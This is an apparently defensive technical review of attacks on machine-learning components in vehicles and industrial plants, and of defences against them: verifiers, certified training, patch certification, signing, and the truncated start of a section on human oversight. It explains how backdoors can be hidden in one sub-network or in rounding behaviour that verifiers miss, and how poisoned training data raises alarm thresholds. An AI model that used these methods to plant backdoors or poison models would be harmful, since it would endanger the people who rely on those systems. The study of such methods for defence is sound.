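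These options differ in how well they resist an attacker. The single network avoids attacks on the tracker, but a printed pattern may still fool it if both channels use the same camera. The radio signal is more independent, since the attacker would have to both change what the camera sees and forge a message. But it also gives the attacker another way into the car.

The best available evidence that using different suppliers helps is the 6.67% transfer rate that Wang, Xie and colleagues found in commercial cars. At that rate, two detectors that differ as much as the public ones do from the cars' own would both fail in about 6% of attacks in the opening example, instead of 54%. But the test did not put two suppliers' detectors in one car, and Knight and Leveson's software experiment showed that separate teams can make the same mistakes.

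The low rate also depends on the attacker not having prepared for the second detector. Cao and colleagues prepared for the camera and the LiDAR together and succeeded more than 91% of the time, even though the two sensors work on different physical principles. Diversity seems to help most when there is at least one channel the attacker has not studied. It may hinder an attacker much less if they can buy the car and study both channels.

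Some researchers still recommend redundancy as a defence against attack. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies and compiled 34 guidelines for safer systems. They recommend comparing redundant components and investigating any disagreement, making decisions by consensus among models with different designs and training data, and keeping a backup ready to take over. The review draws these recommendations from the literature and does not measure how well they work against attacks.

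The advice on diverse models fits the evidence above, but the advice on backups needs more care because Tukur and colleagues allow the backup to be identical to the main component. In their example, an attacker compromises the main controller of a power grid and a second controller takes over. This works if the attacker has broken into only the main controller. If the attacker has falsified the meter readings that both controllers use, an identical backup will make the same mistake.

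Disagreement between models can also serve as a warning. In the lecture slides *Towards using ML in critical applications*, Pataricza proposes running several neural networks on the same input and treating different outputs as a sign of an attack. In the opening example, this comparison would reveal the 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of attacks in which the input fools the first detector but not the second, but it would miss the 54% in which both make the same error.

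With only two channels, the comparison also cannot show which one is right. The usual response when they disagree is to stop the machine, which works if it is safe when switched off, but a drone in flight cannot stop safely. Even where stopping is safe, an attacker who only wants to halt production needs to fool just one channel.

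## How far can the learned component be made robust by proof or training?

Redundancy fails when one input can fool every channel, so it still matters how easily an attacker can fool each learned component. Engineers can try to prove that no change of a certain kind to the input will alter the component's output, or they can train the component on attacks until fewer of them work. A proof is more useful because it also covers attacks nobody has thought of, but it holds only while the attacker stays within its stated limits.

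### What a verifier proves

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range. For an image *x*, the range is usually every image *x′* in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than *e*. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write the condition as

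*f*(*x′*) ≥ 0 for every *x′* within distance *e* of *x*

where *f* measures how far the correct answer's score is ahead of the others. A model that meets this condition has certified robustness around that image. A verifier is sound if every proof it reports is correct, and complete if it finds a proof whenever the condition is true.

Testing cannot prove that the learned component is robust to every small change in an image, because there are too many to try. If each pixel of a 100 by 100 image can move by up to five brightness steps either way, there are 11 to the power of 10,000 possible images. A verifier therefore calculates with ranges of pixel values instead of single images.

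Consider a network with one input *x*, which lies between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), *y* = 1.5 − *h*₁ − *h*₂

The verifier has to prove that *y* is always positive. Bound propagation calculates each neuron's range from the ranges of its inputs. Both hidden neurons lie between 0 and 1, so the calculated range for *y* runs from 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 to 1.5. The proof fails, although *y* never falls below 0.5. The calculation treats the two hidden neurons as independent, so it includes the impossible case where both equal 1.

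Splitting the range at 0 recovers it. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *h*₂ is 0 and *y* is at least 0.5. If *x* is between −1 and 0, then *h*₁ is 0 and *y* is again at least 0.5. These two cases cover every possible input, so the proof is complete.

Better bounds can avoid the split. Between −1 and 1, max(0, *x*) is never more than (*x* + 1)/2, and max(0, −*x*) is never more than (1 − *x*)/2. Therefore

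*y* ≥ 1.5 − (*x* + 1)/2 − (1 − *x*)/2 = 0.5

This version keeps *x* in the formula, so the verifier can cancel the two terms. In a large network even these straight-line bounds become loose, and the leading tools alternate between bounding and splitting. Twenty successive splits can produce about a million cases. The underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

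### What current verifiers can handle

Proof has historically succeeded on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 networks have only 300 neurons each. They take five numbers describing the aircraft's state and choose one of five advisories. Researchers wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy, which gives 186 checks because some properties apply to all 45 networks. Early attempts at these checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

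Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now answered all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds each. The property held in 139 cases, and the tools found a counterexample in each of the other 47.

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026, compared with the eight teams that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied greatly between tasks:

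| Task | Parameters per network | Questions | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

Whether a proof is possible depends on more than the network's size. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its questions let only a single pixel change. The transformers are tiny, and their questions let each pixel change by only one brightness step, yet the winning tool left 77 of the 200 unresolved. Another tool reported proofs for all 200, and nobody refuted them, but it finished tenth overall and gave ten answers elsewhere that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

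The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for driving. The best classifier recognised 96% of German signs in ordinary tests, but no tool proved a single robustness property for any of the classifiers. The sample was small, with three photographs for each of three networks, and the most demanding properties allowed every pixel to change by 15 steps.

The overall figure of 94% does not predict how often a verifier would succeed on a new product, because entrants voted on which tasks to include and the makers of several tasks removed questions that were too easy. Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or unsupported. The winner gave only one such answer, and the runner-up gave none, even though its makers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

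### No formula for a pedestrian

Nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian, so verifiers instead check that the model's answer stays the same for images close to a photograph that a person has labelled.

Proofs for 10,000 labelled photographs give no guarantee about the next image from the camera. Verifying each new image while the car is driving is also impractical. The competition allowed up to 100 seconds for a 32 by 32 pixel image, while a car's camera may take 30 much larger images every second.

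Some requirements are easier to state. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) suggest that an object should not vanish between frames, and that moderate changes in lighting or rotation should not alter the network's answer. At the time, verification tools for image networks did not account for changes over time, and those for moving machines usually handled models with 10 to 15 equations. The gap narrowed a little in 2026, when the competition adopted a new specification language that can compare several runs of the same network, which a rule about successive frames would need.

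Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) are more pessimistic. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, they argue that existing methods cannot deliver provable guarantees for real learned systems, and recommend statistical ones. Their measure of error is

*G* = Σ **1**[the model is wrong on *x*] × *O*(*x*), summed over all inputs *x*

where *O*(*x*) is the probability that *x* occurs in normal operation. This is reasonable for accidents but, like Thomas's failure rates, it assumes that no attacker is choosing the inputs.

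The distance covered by most proofs is also far too small for the attacks in earlier sections. Typical image proofs allow each pixel to change by one to eight brightness steps, but a sticker changes a small area almost completely. When another vehicle reports a car that does not exist, the receiver has no true version of the data from which to measure a distance.

### Proofs about the whole machine

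Closed-loop verification avoids part of this problem by proving something about the machine's movement instead of the model's answer. Fulton and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a stop sign. Every *t* seconds the car chooses whether to brake, with deceleration *b*, or accelerate, with acceleration *A*. It may accelerate only if

2*bD* ≥ *v*² + (*A* + *b*)(*At*² + 2*tv*)

where *D* is its distance from the sign and *v* is its speed. Suppose the car travels at 15 metres per second, brakes at 5 m/s², accelerates at 2 m/s² and makes ten choices a second. The right-hand side is 225 + 7 × 3.02, or about 246, so the car may accelerate only if the sign is at least 24.6 metres away. Simple braking from 15 metres per second takes 22.5 metres. The rest allows for what the car could do in the tenth of a second before its next choice.

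The proof shows that a car that obeys this rule never passes the sign, no matter how many choices it makes or how long it drives. A learned driver can choose freely whenever the inequality holds and must brake when it does not, so nobody has to understand how the driver works for the proof to apply.

Engineers can also build a limited perception error into such a proof. If the car might judge the sign to be up to 2 metres farther away than it is, the rule can require 26.6 metres instead of 24.6. No attack that adds 2 metres or less to the measured distance can then make the car pass the sign. The closed-loop proof gives engineers a specific error limit to test the perception system against, but it does not protect the car if an attacker hides the sign completely.

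Fulton and colleagues list three assumptions behind proofs of this kind:

- The system knows where the relevant objects are, at least to within a stated error.
- The designer has a complete model of what the vehicle and everyone around it might do.
- The designer's equations predict the effect of each action accurately.

An attacker who falsifies sensor data breaks the first, and one who drives a nearby vehicle in an unexpected way may break the second. The third can fail without an attacker. On a wet road where the car in the example can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 37.5 metres to stop. If it starts braking 22.5 metres before the sign, it stops 15 metres past the sign, even though every step of the proof is correct.

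When the controller is a neural network, a verifier can analyse the control loop step by step. It starts with a range of possible states, bounds the controller's outputs, calculates every state the machine could reach next, and repeats. Small overestimates compound, so if each step made the range 5% too wide, it would be more than 11 times its true width after 50 steps.

The 2026 competition included several problems of this type, and the winner did well on them. One set concerned safety certificates for nine control tasks, each with a state described by two to six numbers. A certificate must hold for every state within set limits. The winner settled all 12 questions, half with proofs and half with counterexamples. Another set asked whether a learned controller would keep a simulated quadrotor drone stable. The winner proved this for 68 of 80 regions of the drone's state space and refuted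 it for the rest. However, the problem's makers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

Researchers have also tried to include the camera in closed-loop verification. In a benchmark based on aircraft taxiing, a generative network takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and produces the image the camera would show. Combined with the controller, it forms a network with only four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The competition's winner proved in 59 of 60 cases that the controller stays close to a simpler linear model, which could then help with a closed-loop proof. Such a proof covers only the images the generator can produce, which are unlikely to include a pattern that an attacker has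 painted on the taxiway.

Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* that verifying every part of an autonomous system is unrealistic. They expected more from monitoring the system while it runs and from architectures in which a simple, verified controller can take over.

### When the running network differs from the verified one

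Most verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly and rounds it to 2⁵³. Subtracting first, as in 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, gives 1. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so they can get different outputs from the same network.

Szász and colleagues used sums like this as hidden switches in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One altered version got 98.11% of the digits right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another got 98.11% right when it processed ten images at once and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time, on the same type of graphics processor.

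They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All of them missed the precision switch and the hardest of three switches that depend on the order of addition. That last switch never operated in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried, but a sound verifier should still have allowed for it.

These results mainly concern an attacker who can tamper with the network before verification and knows something about the computer that will run it. In an untampered network, rounding usually matters only when two answers have almost equal scores. But it can still invalidate a proof, and *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented methods for finding inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers.

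One remedy, which limits engineers' choices, is to make the deployed computer always perform the same operations in the same order and at the same precision. A verifier can then follow that exact sequence and bound its rounding errors. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which those errors have a known limit. Either way, the proof applies to one combination of network, software and hardware, so engineers would have to repeat it after changing any of them.

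### A certificate from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker kind of proof, but it works on networks of any size because it never looks inside them. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the noise, *pA* the probability of the most common answer and *pB* that of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than

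*R* = (*s*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

The formula follows from the fact that a change of size *r* shifts every noisy copy by *r*. In the worst case, this lowers Φ⁻¹(*pA*) by *r*/*s* and raises Φ⁻¹(*pB*) by the same amount. The two become equal when *r* reaches *R*, so the original answer remains the most likely one for any smaller change.

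With *s* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.99 and *pB* = 0.01, *R* is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. This is small when each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. The attack in the first section changed 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each, so its size is 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, which is outside the guarantee.

A sticker is much farther outside the certified distance. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values across the three colour channels. Changing each by 0.5 gives a total change of size 0.5 × √3,072, or about 27.7, which is 24 times that distance. Certifying against a change this large with the same probabilities would require an *s* of about 12, and noise that strong would leave nothing recognisable in the image.

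The system also has to estimate *pA* from samples. Even if every noisy copy gives the same answer, it needs about 690 copies to establish with 99.9% confidence that *pA* is at least 0.99. At 30 images a second, the system would have to run more than 20,000 classifications every second.

### Certified defences against patches

Proofs for certified patch defences match the attack by limiting the attacker to a small area of the image, within which pixels can change by any amount. The usual assumption, as in *CertMask* (2025), is one square patch of a stated size, placed anywhere in the image.

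*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes PatchCleanser, which covers parts of the image with masks that are large enough, and overlap enough, that at least one will completely hide the adversarial patch wherever it is. The system classifies the image once under each mask and accepts the answer if all the masks produce the same one. If the answer under one mask differs from the majority, the system keeps that mask in place, adds each of the others in turn, and accepts the minority answer only if it never changes. Otherwise it keeps the majority answer.

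The certificate comes from checking that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If it does, an attacker's patch can't change the answer when a mask hides it, because the masked picture is the same with or without the patch. This holds whichever second mask the system adds. A mask that leaves the patch visible may give a wrong answer, but adding the mask that hides the patch corrects it, so the wrong answer fails the second round.

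On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly. It could guarantee the right answer for 62.1% of images despite any patch covering 2% of the image. The 32 by 32 patch in the smoothing example covers 2% of a 224 by 224 image, so PatchCleanser can give a guarantee where smoothing cannot.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested the same method on traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. The method certified only 1.7% of images for one ordinarily trained classifier and 4.8% for another, because neither had learned to recognise partly covered signs. Training them on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and reduced accuracy on clean images by only 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

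Against patches, the two networks were then right 80.9% and 85.7% of the time. With ordinary training, accuracy with PatchCleanser had been 72.8% and 74.6%, slightly worse than with no defence. The study used only digital patches designed to fool the undefended network, so accuracy might be lower against an attacker who prepared for the defence, but the certified share would not change.

Certifying one image took 666 classifications, which corresponds to one for each of 36 masks and one for each of the 630 pairs of masks. In deployment, an image needs only the 36 single-mask classifications if they all give the same label.

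If a sign 75 centimetres wide filled the image, a 2.4% patch would be about 12 centimetres across. The guarantee would not cover several stickers or one larger sticker. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) found that the certified accuracy of one related defence fell considerably as the patch grew, and that every defence it tested stopped a larger share of real attacks than it could certify. The second result is expected, because the guarantee is about the worst case.

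These certificates are also hard to use on the road because the test of every pair of masks normally uses a clean image, while a car has only the image its camera took, which may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify such images after deployment. Until methods like that are reliable, a figure such as 60% measures how a defence performs on test images and can't be used to tell whether a particular camera image is protected.

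### Training on attacks

Adversarial training gives no proof, but it is simpler and makes the model harder to fool. For each training image, a program searches for the small change that does most damage, and the model then learns the correct answer for the changed image. In symbols, training chooses the weights *w* that minimise

the average over training images of: max over |*d*| ≤ *e* of loss(*x* + *d*, *w*)

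where *d* is the attacker's change to each pixel and the loss measures how wrong the answer is. The search usually takes several steps. If it takes ten, each round of training costs about 11 times as much as usual.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images because some useful clues are easy to fake. Suppose a certain pixel is on average 0.01 brighter in images that contain a pedestrian. A normal model is more accurate if it uses this clue, but an attacker who can change the pixel by 0.02 can reverse it. Adversarial training teaches the model to rely less on such pixels, so it loses a little information on every clean image.

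Researchers usually measure progress on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using attacks that may change each pixel by up to eight brightness steps. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the makers of AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that early published results had often overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points. Longer training does not necessarily improve robustness. In an experiment in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), accuracy under attack peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then fell as training continued.

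In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported that a very large model classified about 74% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, a record at the time. The best ordinary classifiers get nearly all of the same images right without an attack, but almost none under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that larger models and more data would raise accuracy under attack only slowly, and that it would level off near 90%.

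Proof lags well behind these test results. Certified training rewards a network for having output bounds that a verifier can prove. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks of the same design trained this way:

| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 brightness steps | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 brightness steps | 57.2% | 35.5% |

At eight steps, a verifier could guarantee the right answer for barely a third of the images, and the network misclassified more than two-fifths of them even without an attack. The true robustness of such networks may be somewhat higher than the certified figure, because verifiers sometimes run out of time. For a wider version of the two-step network, clean accuracy rose to 85.4% while certified accuracy fell to 60.3%. But the share of images the verifier failed to settle within 1,000 seconds rose from 6.6%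 to 14.3%, which could explain the whole fall in certified accuracy.

Part of the apparent loss in clean accuracy may also come from the choice of architecture. *VanillaBench* (2026) points out that comparing robust models with a leaderboard of ordinary ones mixes the effect of adversarial training with that of architecture.

Training a model against small changes to every pixel does not prepare it for stickers, false objects or printed instructions. Retraining may also achieve little against an attacker with full knowledge of the model, as Pasikhani and colleagues found with plant monitors.

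Even a modest improvement could be valuable in a complete system, because a tracker like the one described earlier ignores brief detection failures. An attack that works slightly less often in each frame may be much less likely to hide a car long enough to defeat the tracker. The benefit is smaller when successive frames show nearly the same scene, since a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. Benchmarks that score single images cannot measure this benefit.

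## What does configuration control miss in a learned component?

Configuration control is meant to ensure that a machine runs the exact version of a learned component that engineers tested or verified.

### From approval to release

Suppose a water company wants to replace the model that monitors its tanks. *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual American procedure for such a change. According to a summary by the Missouri Office of Administration, somebody formally proposes the change, and others review it, analyse its effect on security, test it and approve it before anyone installs it. The company then compares the running system with its approved baseline, the recorded set of versions and settings, to find unauthorised changes.

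The comparison relies on a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash. Engineers record the hash of the approved model, and the plant's computer calculates the hash of the file it receives. Altering one weight among millions changes the hash, and finding a different file with the same hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

A simple checksum is weaker than a cryptographic hash, because an attacker can alter a file and then adjust a few other bytes until the checksum matches again. UN Regulation No. 156, which covers vehicle software updates, counts both checksums and hashes as "integrity validation data", according to the copy of its text on Glama.

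Carmakers follow a similar procedure under that regulation. Zastrow (2021), of the manufacturer Stellantis, explains that carmakers must record each update's purpose, the functions it may affect, and confirmation that it passed adequate checks.

### A perfect match with the wrong file

A matching hash proves that the installed file is the approved one, but it doesn't prove that the file is sound. A learned component's behaviour also depends on training data, pre-trained parts and settings that the configuration record may not include.

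The simplest change to miss is one to a setting stored outside the model. The flow-meter monitor described earlier raised an alarm when its error passed 0.01, and the diverted water produced an error of 0.03. If an attacker changes the threshold to 0.1 in a separate settings file, the monitor raises no alarm. The model's hash still matches because the model itself hasn't changed.

Suppliers often sign only some of a model's files, such as the weights, and leave out templates and other files that control how software uses the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this gap. Signing and checking the whole bundle would have prevented the attack, but the paper reports that this is rare on the open hubs where developers share models.

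### When the training data contain the attack

Poisoning the training data changes what a model learns. Suppose a detector learns that a tank's level averages 50 centimetres in normal operation, with a standard deviation of 2. It raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, or 56 centimetres. If 1% of the training readings come from an attack that raised the level to 70, the alarm threshold rises to 58.6. At 10% it rises to 70.9, and the same attack no longer triggers the alarm.

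Some detectors fail with much less contamination. A nearest-neighbour detector stores its training readings and raises an alarm when a new reading is far from the fifth-closest stored one. Five readings from an attack, even stored among a million good ones, can make that attack pass as normal.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, used the SWaT water-plant recordings to test 11 detectors that learn only from normal operation. In two series of tests, they added attack records to the supposedly normal training data, in amounts equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of it. They chose these records at random in one series and picked those closest to the average normal record in the other. In a third series, they added small random noise to normal records instead.

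They scored each detector with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Attacks made up 12.14% of the records, so a detector that always sounded the alarm would score about 0.22. The table shows eight of the 11 detectors. The last column is the clean score minus the largest loss in any test.

| Detector | How it judges a record | Clean training data | Worst case |
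|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstructs a sequence of 30 records | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Compares how closely training records cluster around it | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based | Compares the angles to nearby training records | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstructs a single record | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbour | Measures the distance to the fifth-closest training record | 0.85 | 0.20 |
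| PCA | Reconstructs it from the main patterns in the data | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram | Checks each sensor's value separately | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Isolation forest | Counts the random splits needed to isolate it | 0.73 | 0.73 |

By this measure, three of the best detectors on clean data ended up no more useful than an alarm that is always on. Even 1% of random attack records, about 2,800 in all, cut the scores of four of the top five by about half or more. PCA, which summarises the data as a whole, barely changed, but it is not an obvious choice because it missed 31% of attack records even after clean training, compared with 20% for the LSTM autoencoder. The noise did little damage, but its size was typically only 15% of each sensor's normal variation.

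The test may exaggerate the damage for detectors that compare records with their neighbours. Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, so an attack record in the test data could come from the same attack as one in the training data, perhaps a second later. The results therefore apply to cases where the training data contain the same attack that the detector later faces, and these detectors might still detect a different attack.

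An approval test on trustworthy data with labelled attacks would catch this contamination, because the company would see the low score and reject the model. The researchers used such data to set every threshold and measure every score, but few plants have recordings of attacks. A test on normal operation alone could miss the problem, because a contaminated detector may raise no more false alarms than a clean one.

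Training data can also be contaminated by accident. Plants store past readings in a database called a historian. Someone who exports those readings may forget to mark an attack or get its start time wrong, and the attack then enters the training data as normal operation.

### Backdoors

A backdoored model can pass even a good approval test. Suppose an attacker trains the linear detector from the first section to give a large weight to a pattern that never occurs in ordinary data. The pattern's value is zero in every ordinary test, so the weight affects the score only when the attacker presents the pattern.

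*BadNets* (2017) showed that researchers could plant a backdoor in a traffic-sign detector without altering the network's architecture, so a design check would find nothing unusual. Chen et al. (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents*, used the movements of nearby vehicles, rather than an object, to trigger backdoors in five learned driving agents.

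A backdoor can also do harm without causing wrong answers. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes backdoors that keep the model accurate but slow it down or increase its energy use when the trigger appears. In a car that makes ten decisions a second, the slowdown can make a correct answer arrive too late to use.

### A backdoor in one mode

A SuperNet is a model that can contain up to 10¹⁹ smaller networks with shared weights, and software switches between them as conditions change. A car could use a large, accurate sub-network while driving slowly in a storm and a small, fast one in sunshine.

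*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) confines a backdoor to one chosen sub-network of a model whose sub-networks share weights. When the researchers planted an ordinary backdoor, it spread to all the sub-networks they sampled, so testing any one of them would have revealed it. Their method penalises the backdoor's effect in other sub-networks during training, and the penalty grows the more a sub-network differs from the target. The attacker needs access to the training process or to a pre-trained model that others will use, and must know how the software chooses between sub-networks.

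In its news release, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, Georgia Tech reports a 99% success rate and says that detection would take 66 times more computing power and time. Both figures come from the paper but need qualifying.

The 99% figure is close to the best result. In 12 tests on traffic signs, the backdoor worked between 75.0% and 99.6% of the time, averaging 94%. The researchers tested image classifiers, using a coloured square added to each picture as the trigger. They did not test a vehicle, so the paper does not support the release's claim that attackers would gain control of one. The rest of the car's software would still have to act on the misread sign.

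The figure of 66 is the average number of sub-networks a defender would have to test to find one that reveals the backdoor. The researchers sampled 1,000 sub-networks for each of 12 attacks on one traffic-sign model and found that between 4 and 67 of them revealed the backdoor. If 4 in 1,000 do, the defender needs 250 tests on average. Two very well-hidden attacks raise the average, and the median is about 30. The backdoor worked 89% of the time on average in these 12 attacks, so the release's two figures do not describe the same typical attack.

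On the other hand, a defender who stops after the average number of tests may well miss the backdoor. If a share *p* of sub-networks reveals it, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

This gives 44 tests for the easiest of the 12 attacks and 748 for the hardest.

If a carmaker's software only ever selects 20 sub-networks, the carmaker can test all 20 instead of sampling at random, and be sure of including the target. Each test still has to detect a backdoor whose trigger the tester does not know.

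### One update for a whole fleet

When a supplier sells the same model to many customers, they all share any flaw in it. Vehicles or plants that run the model then provide no redundancy for one another, just as identical detectors don't, and a remote update can introduce a shared flaw into all of them within minutes.

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 showed how fast this can happen without an attacker. The security company sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its software. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million computers had crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

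The file was genuine, and it had passed CrowdStrike's automatic check because the check had a bug. Some customers had chosen to receive new program versions only after others had tried them, but this file contained data, and that setting did not cover data files of this type. A control that treats a learned component's settings or weights as mere data could have the same gap.

### Provenance, signatures and bills of materials

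A provenance record lists where the training data came from and how the supplier turned them into a model. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition, treats the record as a named party's claim that a particular process produced the model from particular inputs. Anyone who trusts that party can tell which data went into the model, but not whether the data are true. A record of the contaminated water-plant archive would be accurate even though some of the readings were false. The record is mainly useful later, when somebody discovers that a month of readings was false and the company has to find every model trained on them.

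Such records are not yet routine. *AIBoMGen* (2026) notes that commercial training platforms such as Google Colab and AWS SageMaker have no built-in provenance tracking.

A signature on a model, like one on a vehicle's message, proves who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The supplier lists a hash for each file in a manifest and signs the list with a private key, and customers check it with the matching public key. CoSAI recommends signing the model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also recommends checking the signature again just before use, but states that signing does not guarantee performance or robustness. If an attacker has poisoned the supplier's training data, the supplier will unknowingly sign a poisoned model.

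Some large model catalogues have adopted signing. NVIDIA says it signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF, the foundation that helped create the standard NVIDIA uses, also reports a prototype that integrates the standard into Google's Kaggle.

A bill of materials is an inventory of parts, an idea that *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) traces to manufacturing. An AI bill of materials adds data sets, base models and similar items to the usual list of software. A company can use it to check whether it uses a part later found to be bad, provided the supplier listed that part. It does not show that any listed part is safe.

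Public documentation is often too thin for a useful AI bill of materials. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, automatically generated these lists for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, the best-known model hub. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, including 20 points for basic file structure that every list earned. Only 39% of the lists named a data set, and 17% described technical limitations. Almost all had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained anything meaningful.

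Some of the gaps may come from the tool. None of the lists gave the model's intended use, which suggests that the generator failed to extract it, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that such limits could affect the results. The study also measures what public pages contain, not how many suppliers of safety-critical systems provide such lists. *AIBoMGen* says adoption is generally low and attributes this to limited awareness, immature tools and the manual work involved.

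### Approving and releasing the next version

Retraining produces a new version even if the code doesn't change. If each version had to repeat the test described earlier for Sizewell B, a component retrained every week would have to handle more than 650 demands a day without failing. According to the software company itemis, Regulation No. 156 requires a carmaker to assess whether each update affects the vehicle's existing approval.

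Repeat approval shows that the new version passes the tests, but a backdoored version may pass them too. It can also miss slow poisoning if engineers compare each version only with the one before. If they accept any rise of up to 5% in an alarm level, 12 retrainings can raise it by about 80%. Comparing every version with the original as well would reveal the drift. A component that learns continuously is even harder to control, because it has no fixed version to approve.

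In a staged release, the supplier updates a few machines first and watches for trouble. Suppose an update has a fault that affects one journey in 10,000. If the supplier installs it on 10,000 cars out of a million and each makes two journeys a day, the fault should appear about twice a day, while 99% of the fleet is still without the update. A staged release can miss a backdoor, because it causes no failures until the attacker uses the trigger, and the attacker can wait until every car has the update.

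Rollback reinstalls an earlier version. UL, a certification company, says that carmakers must be able to restore the previous state when an update fails or is interrupted. Rollback works only if the machine can still start and accept the older version. After the CrowdStrike failure, staff had to repair many computers by hand because the machines crashed before they could download the corrected file.

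The earlier version must also be clean. If false readings have been in a plant's archive for a year, several past versions of its monitor may have been trained on them, and engineers would need the provenance records to know how far back to go.

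## Can a human operator catch the attack in time?

Configuration control cannot stop an approved model from acting on false data, so a person may be the last protection. How much that person can do depends on their job. Some operators approve each action before the machine takes it. Others supervise a machine that acts by itself and step in if something looks wrong. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses the standard names for these arrangements, human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. Other people review the records afterwards to find out what happened and prevent a repeat.

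In any of these roles, a person needs time, true information, attention and controls that work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a similar list, which includes the power to change the outcome and the motivation to do the job properly.

### How long a driver takes

A driving system typically updates its decisions every 50 to 100 milliseconds. No one could approve each decision, because that would mean responding to 10 to 20 requests a second. Supervision is more realistic, because the driver acts only when something goes wrong.

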